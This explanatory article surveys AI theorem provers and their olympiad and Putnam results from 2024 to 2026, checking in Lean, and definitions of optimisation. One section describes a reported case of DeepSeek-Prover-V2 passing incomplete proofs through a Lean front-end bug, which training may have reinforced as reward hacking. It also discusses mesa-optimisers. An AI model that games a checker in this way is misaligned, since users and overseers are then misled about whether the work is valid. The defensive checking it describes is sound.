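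Problem 1 of the IMO took the full 16.5 hours, while the other four took from under a minute to eight hours. Myers (2025) said this suggests that some kinds of combinatorics are hard to do in Lean, perhaps for anyone or perhaps only for AI systems. He also wondered whether some of the PutnamBench problems that AI systems still couldn't solve had faulty formal statements.

The PutnamBench record did not last. Logical Intelligence claims on its *Aleph prover* page that its system had solved all 672 problems in the benchmark's current version by August 2026.

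Outsiders can check ByteDance's published proofs but can't rerun Seed-Prover. Zhu, one of its developers, said in a discussion among Lean users that neither its code nor its model was open (Xue and Zhu, 2026). Some outside evidence comes from lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, a public benchmark of hard theorems, most of which have known informal proofs. Participants submit Lean proofs, and a program checks them. At the start of June 2026, Seed-Prover ranked first with 45 solved problems, including Brouwer's fixed-point theorem and the existence of Nash equilibria. Three months later, another system, Axiom Prover, led with 264.

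## What do the olympiad results of 2024, 2025 and 2026 show when compared?

The best score announced for an AI system at the IMO rose from 28 in 2024 to 35 in 2025 and 42 in 2026, one more problem each year. The methods behind the top scores also changed. The 2024 score came from formal search. In 2025, language models writing ordinary prose matched the best formal prover, and in 2026 most of the claimed perfect scores were for general language models.

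The table adds several systems to those already described. Gemini Deep Think is a version of Google's language model that reasons for longer before it answers. Celia comes from Huawei, and dots-note-3.0 comes from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company also known as RedNote. Claude Opus 5 is a general model from Anthropic. The last row shows a test by Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures.

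| Year | System | Proofs in | Solved | Time | Human help | Graded by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Lean and a geometry language | 4 (28 points) | 2–3 days for each of three problems, 19 seconds for the fourth | Translation of the problems | Gowers and Myers |
| 2025 | Aristotle | Lean, plus a geometry engine | 5 (no official score) | Not disclosed | Translation of the problems | Lean, without olympiad marking |
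| 2025 | Seed-Prover | Lean, plus a geometry engine | 4 by the deadline (30 points), a fifth later | Up to 3 days per problem before the deadline | Translation of the problems | IMO |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | Prose | 5 (35 points) | Contest hours | General hints and past solutions, supplied beforehand | IMO coordinators |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | Prose | 5 (35 points) | Contest hours | None reported | Three former medallists recruited by OpenAI |
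| 2026 | Celia; dots-note-3.0 | Not reported | 6 each (42 points) | A set limit of unreported length | Forbidden, according to Xiaohongshu | IMO organisers, according to Xiaohongshu |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Prose | 6 (42 points) | Up to 256,000 tokens per solution | None reported | Three AI models, and unnamed experts for a quarter of the solutions |
| 2026 | Systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, tested by Das | Not reported | 6 each (42 points) | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

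### Prose proofs in 2025

Richard Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points in 2025. Both companies said their models read the official problem statements and worked within the students' two 4.5-hour sessions. Nobody had to translate the problems into Lean, so the two main objections to the 2024 result, time and translation, no longer applied.

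Google DeepMind's score is better confirmed, because the contest's own coordinators marked it. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, a commentary on the two results, quotes the company as saying that it gave Gemini a set of good solutions to earlier problems and general tips on how to approach IMO questions. The company also said that Deep Think could explore several possible solutions at once and combine them before answering. The model was therefore still doing some kind of search, although no checker like Lean's guided it.

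All the systems failed on Problem 6, which was to find the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid while leaving one square in each row and column bare. The minimum is 2,112, and the obvious plan of leaving the diagonal bare takes 4,048. On a 4 × 4 grid, the same plan takes six tiles, but five are enough if four 1 × 2 tiles surround a central 2 × 2 tile like the sails of a windmill.

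A solver has to find the better pattern and then prove that no arrangement beats it. Five students had perfect scores that year, so humans could solve the problem.

### The perfect scores of 2026

Huawei and Xiaohongshu were the first companies to announce perfect scores. An AFP story in The Standard, *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*, reports that companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam and had to submit their solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the organisers graded its solutions. Seven of the 666 students also got the perfect score of 42.

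According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026), Xiaohongshu said the rules forbade hints, edits to the answers and any human choice among several solutions. The newspaper adds that the companies had not published enough for outsiders to compare their computing resources or number of attempts. Official grading would be strong evidence, but the companies are the only source for it in these two reports.

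The system card for Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic, 2026) describes Anthropic's own test, in which the model wrote four solutions to each problem without tools. Another model drafted a marking scheme for each problem, which Anthropic checked against published solutions. Three models then judged each solution separately, and a solution counted only if all three accepted it. They accepted all 24.

Relying only on the three judges would be a serious weakness, because two were Anthropic's own models. Human experts also marked one solution to each problem, chosen in advance by Anthropic, and gave each one 7 points. Anthropic doesn't name the experts, and only models judged the other 18 solutions. Still, all four solutions to every problem were accepted, which suggests a reliable ability more than a lucky run.

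Das's test is the weakest of the three pieces of evidence. AFP reports his LinkedIn claim without saying who marked the solutions or whether the models could search the web. Web access would matter because Evan Chen's *IMO 2026 Solution Notes* (2026) contained solutions to all the problems by 17 July. Menlo Ventures has also invested in Anthropic, so Das has an interest in the result.

His list includes Axiom Math, the company behind the Lean prover AxiomProver. If Axiom's six solutions are Lean proofs, the company can settle whether they are valid, regardless of who marked them, by publishing them with their formal statements, which it couldn't do with prose solutions.

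The 2024 marks, given by two named judges, and the official 2025 marks are better confirmed than any perfect score from 2026. But several competing developers reported perfect scores in 2026, so leading models could probably solve every problem on that year's paper, even if any one of the claims is doubtful.

### AxiomProver at the Putnam

Like Seed-Prover 1.5, AxiomProver is an agentic prover, built on language models that call tools as they work. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* describes it as a "multi-agent ensemble", meaning that several agents work on the proof. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), researchers supply a problem in ordinary language, the system translates it into Lean and develops a proof, and a separate checker verifies every step. Axiom has said much less about how the agents divide the work.

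AxiomProver's best-documented contest is the Putnam of 6 December 2025, which had twelve problems in two three-hour halves. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) says that an official proctor sent the company each half after that half had begun. AxiomProver solved eight problems by the end of the exam and the other four within days. The median human score was 2 out of 120.

| Problem | Minutes | Tokens | Lines of Lean | Solved by the end of the exam |
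|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 110 | 7 million | 652 | Yes |
| A2 | 185 | 6 million | 556 | Yes |
| A3 | 165 | 8 million | 1,333 | Yes |
| A4 | 107 | 8 million | 960 | Yes |
| A5 | 518 | 9.1 million | 2,054 | No |
| A6 | 259 | 16 million | 588 | No |
| B1 | 270 | 7 million | 1,386 | Yes |
| B2 | 65 | 2 million | 417 | Yes |
| B3 | 43 | 2.9 million | 340 | Yes |
| B4 | 112 | 249,000 | 1,061 | No |
| B5 | 354 | 18 million | 1,495 | Yes |
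| B6 | 494 | 21 million | 1,019 | No |

The listed times are hard to interpret. B1 and B5 are listed at 270 and 354 minutes, yet Axiom counts both as solved within a 180-minute half of the exam. These figures may add together the time of agents working in parallel. B4 is listed at only 112 minutes but was solved after the exam, so its figure probably leaves out earlier failed attempts. Anyone can recompile the finished proofs with a command that Axiom supplies, but can't recover the running times from them.

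The proofs are long and often plain. One of Axiom's mathematicians had a solution to B4 that fits in a single picture, while AxiomProver wrote over a thousand lines working through cases. AxiomProver also solved A6, which nearly everyone at the company had failed to solve.

A3 surprised the team because it is a game, and provers had been weak at games. Two players start from a string of zeros and take turns changing one digit by 1, using only the digits 0, 1 and 2. They may never repeat a string, and a player who can't move loses. The second player can win by always changing the first non-zero digit from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 1. This reply is always available because it uses up the strings in pairs. The proof doesn't require a search through the possible games, and Axiom concedes that it "got a bit lucky" with the problem.

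### General models with an organised search

AxiomProver's inner workings are mostly private, but another agentic prover shows in detail what can replace a search over tactics. Kung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, built it at Google and the University of California, Los Angeles, around Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model with no special training as a Lean prover. LEAP handles each goal as follows:

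1. The model writes an informal proof, translates it into Lean and revises it in response to error messages.
2. If that fails, the model writes a plan with intermediate lemmas and turns it into a Lean outline. Lean checks that the goal follows from the lemmas, which still contain `sorry`.
3. A second model call reviews the outline and rejects it if the lemmas look irrelevant or no easier than the goal.
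4. LEAP stores the accepted lemmas and treats each of them as a new goal. When a branch fails, it goes back and tries another plan.

LEAP stores its goals in an AND–OR graph. The graph resembles Seed-Prover 1.5's tree of lemmas, but two plans in it can share a lemma, which LEAP then has to prove only once.

The review in step 3 partly serves as a value function. Without the reviewer, LEAP failed to solve Putnam problem A5 in eight attempts. In one of them, it unfolded a definition to make a lemma, then folded it back and arrived at the statement it had started from, and Lean accepted every step. With the reviewer, LEAP solved the problem in two attempts. This evidence comes from one problem, which Kung and colleagues chose because it was hard.

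LEAP was tested on Lean-IMO-Bench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems that experts had formalised by hand. The counts below were calculated from the reported percentages.

| System | Basic set (30) | Advanced set (30) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2, a specialised open model, 128 tries | 3 | 0 | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, 128 tries | 6 | 1 | 12% |
| Numina-Lean-Agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13 | 7 | 33% |
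| Aristotle | 23 | 6 | 48% |
| LEAP without shared lemmas | 22 | 12 | 57% |
| Numina-Lean-Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 | 13 | 60% |
| LEAP | 25 | 17 | 70% |

Kung and colleagues summarise the gain as a rise from under 10% to 70%. The figure of under 10% fits single attempts, about 2% of which succeeded, but Gemini alone solved 12% of the problems when given 128 attempts at each.

Gemini's difficulty was mostly with Lean. An older version, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had proved 55% of the basic problems in prose on the first try, according to human graders. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in under 5% of attempts in Lean, and giving it a correct informal proof to translate hardly helped. Feedback helped more. With feedback, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 37% of the basic problems in one attempt with up to 20 revisions, while without it, 128 separate attempts at each problem solved 20%. Goedel-Prover-V2 gained nothing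 from the same feedback.

The comparison with Aristotle needs some care because LEAP's developers ran it on a benchmark they had built. Both systems got two attempts per problem, but they may have used different amounts of computation. Combinatorics also remained difficult for LEAP, which solved only two of the eight advanced combinatorics problems but every algebra and number theory problem in both sets.

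LEAP later solved all twelve Putnam problems in a reported total of 822 minutes, compared with 2,682 for AxiomProver. This is only weak evidence that LEAP is faster, because there are doubts about what AxiomProver's minutes measure.

### Was tree search needed?

In 2024, AlphaProof's search over single tactics was the only approach that had reached a medal score on problems outside geometry. A year later, models that wrote proofs in prose matched or beat every formal prover, in less time than AlphaProof had needed for one problem. Claude Opus 5 solved the 2026 paper with no tools at all. It considered any alternatives within its own reasoning, without an outside program keeping a tree of them. An explicit search tree is therefore not necessary for solving olympiad problems, though it may have been the best available method in 2024.

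For proofs in Lean, the evidence suggests that what the search works on has changed. Four rows of the last table use Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the number of problems solved is 7, 20, 34 or 42 depending on the system around the model. Numina-Lean-Agent, which gives the model flexible tools but no explicit graph of goals, solved 20. This suggests that an organised search over lemmas still helps a great deal. Numina may have trailed the systems that solved 34 and 42 partly because it fits Gemini poorly, since its usual set-up uses a different model and did much better.

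General models have thus overtaken specialised provers mainly when they work inside such a system. Alone, they still write Lean badly.

### Tree search on a small budget

These comparisons leave out the very high cost of training the general models. By contrast, Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, rebuilt AlphaProof's method at Charles University in Prague with modest hardware. NanoProof learned first from 10 billion tokens of mathematical text and about 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib, and then from its own proofs. The reinforcement learning took 45 hours on a machine with eight graphics processors.

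NanoProof solved 50.8% of the school competition problems in the MiniF2F test set, with 16 attempts at each. It did better than HyperTree Proof Search, which used about 90 times as much computation. Kripner and Straka estimate that AlphaProof used more than 10,000 times as much computation as NanoProof.

NanoProof gained some of its efficiency by wasting fewer steps. It discarded about 18% of otherwise valid tactics because they led back to a goal it was already working on. It also pruned its finished proofs, and 59% of those longer than one tactic contained an unnecessary step. Such pruning would remove oddities like the induction on 12 in AlphaProof's olympiad proof.

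In absolute terms NanoProof is far behind, and Kripner and Straka say that it can't handle IMO or Putnam problems. They cite these scores on the same test set:

| System | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| NanoProof | Tree search, trained from scratch | 50.8% |
| BFS-Prover-V2 (32 billion parameters) | Step-by-step search with a pretrained language model | 86.1% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | Whole proofs from a pretrained language model | 88.1% |
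| Seed-Prover | Whole proofs, with revision and lemmas | 99.6% |

BFS-Prover-V2 and Goedel-Prover-V2 score almost the same, although one searches step by step and the other writes whole proofs. Unlike NanoProof, both start from large pretrained models, and that pretraining alone takes about a thousand times as much computation as NanoProof's entire training. The table therefore suggests that pretraining explains more of the gap than the choice of search does, though the test conditions differ too much to prove it. Kripner and Straka leave open whether small models with tree search can compete with large general models at equal computation, and no one has run that comparison.

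Geometry is a partial exception. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* reports that HAGeo, which runs on ordinary processors and uses no neural network, solved 28 of 30 past olympiad geometry problems. Explicit search that uses little compute works well there because it has to add only a few points to the diagram.

### What formal checking still adds

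A perfect score for proofs written in prose depends on the graders' judgement. Anthropic used a marking scheme, three judging models and a panel of people, who read only six of the 24 solutions. For AxiomProver's Lean proof of A5, a person has to judge only the formal statement, and a program checks the roughly 2,000 lines of proof.

The difference matters more outside contests, where no marking scheme or official solution exists. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large collection of new results from an unreleased general model and Lean versions of some proofs. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, lists 188 of the papers, mostly in theoretical computer science and combinatorics, and marks the families of results that have a Lean formalisation. He quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the results without a formalisation "could have issues".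 A specialist still has to read the arguments in the unformalised papers line by line.

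## Can a search satisfy the checker without solving the problem?

A search can produce a proof that Lean accepts and still leave the original problem unsolved. The formal statement may differ from the problem, its assumptions may contradict each other, or the software around Lean's kernel may accept a file without a complete proof. AI researchers call this specification gaming, which means satisfying the literal objective without doing what the designer intended. The term doesn't imply that the system meant to deceive anyone.

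### A proof of a different statement

In ordinary mathematics, no number x satisfies 1/x = 0. In Lean, the claim that such a number exists has a one-line proof:

```
theorem zero_reciprocal : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 := by
  exact ⟨0, div_zero 1⟩
```

The symbol `∃` means "there is", and `ℝ` means the real numbers. Division in Lean must return a value for every input, so Mathlib defines any number divided by 0 as 0, which Lean users call a junk value. The proof supplies x = 0 and cites that rule. The theorem is true of Lean's division, but not of division as most people understand it. Subtraction in Lean's natural numbers can also return a junk value, because 2 − 3 equals 0. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, lists both among the common sources of faulty benchmark problems.

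In *Formalization of Erdős problems*, the mathematician Boris Alexeev describes mistakes he came across while running Aristotle on problems from Thomas Bloom's Erdős website. The Lean version of problem 480 required m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0, and Aristotle found a counterexample that relied on this error. Problem 56 already had a counterexample from 1994, with a parameter equal to 212. When Alexeev tried to formalise it, Aristotle found a trivial counterexample with numbers as small as 2, because the conjecture as written lacked an assumption mathematicians had taken for granted.

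Experts make these mistakes too. While testing Aristotle on a few chapters of Terence Tao's Lean textbook on real analysis, Harmonic found four exercises that were false as written. The appendix to *Aristotle* gives a disproof of each.

| Claim in the exercise | Why it is false |
|---|---|
| f has derivative L at x₀ exactly when, for every ε > 0 and all x close enough to x₀, the gap between f(x) and f(x₀) + L(x − x₀) is less than ε times the distance from x to x₀ | At x = x₀, both the gap and the distance are 0, and 0 is not less than 0. "Less than" should be "at most". |
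| (x − 2)/(x − 1) has derivative 1/(x₀ − 1)² at every x₀ | The function has no derivative at x₀ = 1. |
| 3 is not an isolated point of the set that contains 3 and all numbers between 1 and 2 | Every other point of the set is more than 1 away from 3. |
| Every bounded set has points arbitrarily close to its least upper bound | The empty set has no points, though Lean gives it a least upper bound of 0. |

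Aristotle proved all the other exercises that Harmonic gave it, and the textbook's repository now contains corrected versions of the four. These errors were easy to notice because a sound checker never accepts a proof of a false statement, and Aristotle also searches for disproofs. An error is harder to notice when it leaves the statement true but makes it much easier to prove than intended.

### Erdős problem 124

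One Friday night in late November 2025, Alexeev chose several open problems from the Erdős website, started Aristotle on them and went to bed. He woke to an email reporting that Aristotle had solved problem 124.

The problem starts with a few whole numbers, called bases, such as 3, 4 and 7. Each base has a list of its powers, which begins 1, 3, 9, 27 for 3, then 1, 4, 16, 64 for 4, and 1, 7, 49 for 7. The question is which whole numbers are sums of entries from these lists, using each entry at most once. The fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, must add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the sum is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.

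In the version that Aristotle solved, the lists include the 1s, and the proof is short. Merge the lists in increasing order and let N be any entry. For a base d, the powers below N add up to

1 + d + … + dᵏ⁻¹ = (dᵏ − 1)/(d − 1)

where dᵏ is the first power that is at least N. The sum is therefore at least (N − 1)/(d − 1). Adding over all the bases gives at least N − 1, because of the condition on the fractions. So no entry is more than 1 larger than the sum of the entries before it. A known result, Brown's criterion, then implies that every positive whole number is a sum of entries.

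The harder version comes from a 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li. It removes the 1s, and possibly more of the small powers, and asks whether all sufficiently large numbers are still sums. The bases must then have no common factor, because otherwise every sum would be a multiple of it. Without the 1s, the calculation above guarantees too little, so the short proof fails. After Aristotle's result, Alexeev wrote that this version still appeared to be open.

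Readers noticed the difference within a day. Nguyễn (2025) started a discussion, *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, in which Kevin Buzzard asked for someone to check the Lean statement and the literature "before everyone goes crazy". Bloom then explained that Erdős had asked both versions and that Aristotle had solved the easier one, which appears in two fairly obscure collections from 1997. He thought Erdős might have miswritten the problem there, though he called this speculation. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Tao as saying that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis.

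The discrepancy arose when Erdős restated his own problem, not in the translation into Lean, so comparing the Lean file with the web page would not have revealed it. Mindplex also quotes Alexeev, who believed that the Lean theorem faithfully expressed a slightly stronger form of the conjecture on the website. Bloom has since changed the wording on the site. Aristotle did settle a question that Erdős had asked in print, but "solved a problem open for 30 years" is misleading about its difficulty, since Bloom doubted that anyone had tried seriously.

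### A theorem about nothing

Goldbach's conjecture, a famous problem from 1742, claims that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. One way to write this is that 2n + 2 is such a sum whenever n is greater than 0. Suppose a translator reverses the inequality:

```
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h : n < 0) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = 2 * n + 2 := by
  exact absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)
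```

The natural numbers, `ℕ`, start at 0, so no n satisfies the assumption `h`. The proof derives a contradiction from `h`, and anything follows from a contradiction. Lean accepts the theorem, but any other conclusion about 2n + 2 could be proved from `h` in the same way, so the theorem contains no information about primes. Mathematicians call such a theorem vacuously true.

A statement can also be vacuous in a single case, which is usually harmless. The Lean version of the grasshopper problem that Lau studied allows n = 0 jumps. The theorem is vacuous in that case because it assumes fewer than zero forbidden points, but it is unaffected for every positive n.

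Rute reports some false problems and some entirely vacuous ones in ProverBench, a test set released by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, and in a widely used version of miniF2F. A prover gets credit for a vacuous problem without doing the mathematics, but it cannot solve a false one. Rute guesses that false problems are more common than vacuous ones, so cleaning up a benchmark could raise scores.

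### A proof that never reached the kernel

The kernel's guarantee covers only the theorems it receives. At the end of April 2025, DeepSeek presented DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and claimed that it solved 49 problems on PutnamBench, well above earlier results. Jiang (2025) started a discussion, *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, in which Lean users at first praised the prover. The next day Wang Jingting, who had tried the smaller of the two models, pointed out that both sample proofs in the paper's appendix seemed to prove nothing of substance. Rute noticed that one of them did not use most of the problem's assumptions.

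Pietro Monticone tested both proofs in the version of Lean that DeepSeek had used and found them incomplete. Another user, Auguste Poiroux, rechecked the company's published miniF2F solutions with a script and reported no problems. Monticone then found an incomplete proof among them. The script had missed this proof because it relied on Lean's warning about placeholders, which never appeared. A text search of the published miniF2F files found no other proof that used the suspect command.

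Rute later listed at least three affected proofs, one from miniF2F and two Putnam solutions by the smaller model. In each, a combination of commands left a gap that this old version of Lean did not report. Lean also failed to register the theorem, so the kernel never checked it. The flaw was in Lean's front end, the part that processes typed text, and newer versions had already fixed it. DeepSeek had apparently counted a proof as successful if Lean gave no error message. Patrick Massot, a mathematician in the discussion, saw that as the main fault, since the company's software never confirmed that the kernel had accepted the proof.

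Rute expected the miniF2F score to change by only one problem, less than a percentage point. He couldn't judge the effect on the PutnamBench score because DeepSeek had not yet published its proofs for that benchmark. George Tsoukalas, who verifies PutnamBench solutions, had received the proofs and was still checking them.

Separately, Rute notes that one of the paper's printed proofs is of a mistranslated miniF2F theorem. According to InfoQ (2025), Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research organisation Epoch AI, also publicly raised possible mistranslations.

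### What each check catches

Lean users have several ways to test a claimed proof, and each leaves something out.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling the whole file | Errors that Lean reports | Placeholders, which produce only a warning |
| Listing the axioms | Placeholders, `native_decide` and axioms that the prover added | Wrong or vacuous statements |
| Running the compiled theorems through the kernel again | Theorems that entered the file without a valid proof | Theorems absent from the file, and wrong statements |
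| Comparing the proved theorem with the original Lean statement | Altered or missing theorems | Mistakes in the original Lean statement |
| Searching for a disproof, or for a contradiction in the assumptions | Many false or vacuous statements | True statements that are easier than intended |
| Having an expert read the statement | In principle, any mismatch with the problem | Whatever the expert overlooks |

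The DeepSeek case shows why one check isn't enough. Rute says re-running the kernel is generally the gold standard, but that alone would have missed these proofs because the bad theorems never got into the compiled file. Listing the axioms would have exposed them by accident, since Lean would have reported an error that the theorem didn't exist. But during the same investigation, Thomas Zhu found an unrelated flaw in a newer test version of Lean that made it list no axioms for a theorem containing a placeholder.

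SafeVerify and comparator each combine several of these checks in a program that runs separately from the prover. Each program starts from a trusted file containing the intended Lean statement, confirms that the submission proves that statement using only permitted axioms, and runs the proof through the kernel again. According to *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025* (Zhao, 2026), Axiom says it verified its published Putnam solutions with SafeVerify. The lean-eval leaderboard uses comparator.

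The organisation that develops Lean built comparator to withstand deliberate attempts to cheat, according to Epoch AI, which uses it for a benchmark of 68 Erdős problems. Epoch AI took 50 of the formal statements from an existing collection, had an AI system write the other 18, and warns that errors may remain. If one of the statements is wrong, comparator will confirm a proof of the wrong theorem.

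A simple precaution is to keep the prover from writing the statement it has to prove. Alexeev's automated pipeline takes the theorem from Google DeepMind's public collection of formalised conjectures and attaches Aristotle's proof to it. This prevents a model from weakening the theorem, but someone still has to read the statement. Alexeev found wrong statements more often than he expected and called for better tools to detect them.

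### Cheating, or finding whatever passes?

Nothing in the Erdős case suggests cheating. Aristotle's target was the theorem in the Lean file, and it proved that theorem, as an honest mathematician given the same file would have done.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is harder to judge. In Jiang's discussion, Rute first described the miniF2F proof as a likely case of an AI agent finding and exploiting a bug, but later that day he apologised for being "too sensationalist". Zhu replied that a model only has to write the offending command once to find the bug. Reinforcement learning then rewards every proof that passes the check, sound or not. In a discussion that Rute opened a few days later, a participant expected the same of any prover trained this way, because training treats these proofs as correct.

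Rute's one good argument against the trick being learned was that a model that had mastered it could have "solved" every problem, yet only one of the miniF2F solutions used it. Leni Aniva suggested that training had not gone on long enough for the habit to take over. Rute's later list cites DeepSeek's paper as evidence that the trick was common in the smaller model, which counts against his first argument. A habit strengthened by training would explain that better than a single accident would.

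Neither explanation requires the model to distinguish a proof from a file that merely passes. Cheating, in the ordinary sense, does. Some experiments could look for that distinction:

- Researchers could count how often the trick appears at each stage of training. A steady rise after its first success would show reinforcement, though not intent.
- They could give the model the same problems and tell it truthfully that either a weak or a strict checker will judge the result. If it used the trick only under the weak checker, it would have to be taking the difference into account.
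- They could repair the flaw and watch what happens next. A habit should persist for a while and then fade as it stops earning rewards, while a model that was looking for loopholes might start testing for others.
- They could read the model's reasoning for remarks that a step is false but will pass. Silence would prove little, since a model may not write down everything that affects its output.

The participants had the final proofs and could run the model, but they had no training records, and none of them reported an experiment of this kind. The evidence suggests that the model used a shortcut that passed a weak check, and that training may have reinforced it. The evidence doesn't show that the model knew the proofs were incomplete.

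### Wrong statements in training and in use

A wrong translation did little harm to AlphaProof's training, which could use either a proof or a disproof as practice, but it can mislead a user. Someone who wants to know whether Goldbach's conjecture is true might get a kernel-checked proof about natural numbers below 0, which doesn't answer the question.

A flaw in the checker is worse for learning than a bad translation, since it rewards mathematically invalid steps. The participant who expected such exploits from any prover trained by reinforcement learning therefore advised laboratories to use the safest available checker during training, not only when they report results. Stricter checking slows training, but he thought that was better than discovering the flaw after the computation was done.

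## Is proof search goal-directed optimisation under the definitions in use?

AlphaProof's hand-coded search counts as optimisation under most of the definitions that AI safety researchers use. Whether the neural network inside it also counts is less clear. No single test can settle either question, because the field has no accepted formal definition of an optimising system. According to *Defining optimization*, an outline of the problem by researchers working on such a definition, people tend to feel that they "know it when they see it".

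Much depends on which part of AlphaProof one examines:

- The written search is the ordinary code that grows the tree.
- The network supplies the policy and the value function. Its weights, the numbers that determine its output, stay fixed during an ordinary search.
- The training process adjusts those weights to fit successful proofs.

During test-time reinforcement learning, all three run together on one problem.

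### Searching for what scores well

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system.

AlphaProof's hand-coded search fits this definition. Its possible plans are sequences of tactics. The program scores unfinished sequences by the estimated number of tactics left, and Lean checks whether a sequence is a finished proof. Hubinger and colleagues similarly count the hard-coded tree search in Go and chess programs as an optimiser, even though learned heuristics guide it.

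The training process also counts as optimisation, because it searches possible weights for ones that predict better. It is less clear whether the trained network does. Training optimises an image classifier to make few errors, but the finished classifier generally doesn't optimise anything when it labels a picture. AlphaProof's network could likewise have learned to produce good tactics without comparing alternatives.

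Hubinger and colleagues call a trained network a mesa-optimiser if it runs a search of its own. AlphaProof's tree search doesn't make it a mesa-optimiser, because programmers wrote that search and its scoring rule. In a mesa-optimiser, both come from training, so the objective may differ from the one the programmers specified.

The paper includes a toy model of when training would produce such a network. Suppose training supplies P bits of optimisation and has to spread them over N kinds of problem that each need a different approach. A network that has learned to search adds x bits to whatever problem it is working on, but learning to search uses up f(x) bits of the training. Each problem then gets

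(P − f(x)) / N + x

As an invented example, suppose P is 1,000 bits and learning a search that adds 20 bits per problem uses 500 of it. With 10 kinds of problem, a network without search gets 100 bits per problem and a network with search gets 70 (500/10 + 20). With 100 kinds, the network without search gets 10 and the one with search gets 25 (500/100 + 20), so greater variety favours search. Theorems are varied, which is some reason to expect a prover's network to learn search. But Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that the network has less need to learn its own search if the prover already has a strong hand-coded one.

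### Why good results are not enough

The emphasis on internal structure owes much to Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), which criticised definitions that count a system as optimising something if that thing turns out much better than it would if the system were absent or behaved at random. A bottle cap meets this definition because water would be far more likely to escape without it, but the cap is only a rigid object that somebody designed. Filan's liver also counts as an optimiser of his bank balance, since he couldn't earn money without it.

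AlphaProof needs Lean's kernel to verify its proofs, and its results would be worthless if the kernel accepted terms at random. But the kernel only checks the terms it receives and never searches for a proof, just as a bottle cap holds water in without searching for a way to do so.

The test can also miss real optimisers, as Filan argues in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. Suppose a second prover would take over if AlphaProof failed. A proof would appear either way, so AlphaProof's presence would make no difference to the outcome, even though AlphaProof did the searching.

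Filan wants a definition that people can apply by reading a program, before they run it. He can tell that gradient ascent is an optimisation algorithm because each step improves its objective a little. AlphaProof's search code passes by the same standard, but its network has 3 billion weights, and nobody can tell whether they implement a search just by reading them. In a later review of his post, Filan wrote that he knew of no definition that met his requirements.

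### How many bits is a proof worth?

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts from the result instead. His measure needs a ranking of outcomes and a baseline, which describes how likely each outcome would be without any optimisation. The optimisation power is then

bits = log₂(1 / chance that the baseline does at least as well)

AlphaProof initially samples six tactics at each state. Suppose a theorem needs ten steps and only one of the six tactics is right at each. Then only one of the 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 possible paths succeeds. Random choice would find it about once in 60 million tries, so finding the proof counts as log₂(6¹⁰), or about 26 bits, of optimisation. Each step contributes log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits.

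That number depends on the baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of such proposals, makes the dependence explicit by assuming a default distribution, such as what would happen if nobody acted. The same proof can have very different scores:

| Baseline | Chance of success | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Typing ten tactics at random, 20 characters each, from 100 symbols | 1 in 10⁴⁰⁰ | 1,329 |
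| Blind choice among 20 tactics at each step | 1 in 10 trillion | 43 |
| Blind choice among six tactics | 1 in 60 million | 26 |
| The same, if 1,000 of the paths lead to a proof | 1 in 60,000 | 16 |
| The same, with one right path but 4,000 different tries | 1 in 15,000 | 14 |
| The trained network alone, if it picks the right tactic half the time | 1 in 1,024 | 10 |
| The trained network alone, if it is right nine times in ten | 1 in 3 | 1.5 |

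These rows also show how much each part of AlphaProof contributes. If the network picks correctly half the time, its choices account for 16 of the 26 bits and the programmed search for the other 10. If it picks correctly nine times in ten, the search adds only 1.5 bits. Compared with random typing, nearly all the gain comes from training, which taught the network to write sensible tactics.

The measured optimisation also depends on how much each step does. With six options at each step, AlphaProof's two-tactic proof from the 2020 IMO counts as only about 5 bits (log₂ 36), even though its second tactic performs a long calculation.

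In a related objection, a commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that the measure ignores the number of trials. A program that tried all 60 million paths in order would score 26 bits, the same as one that went straight to the answer.

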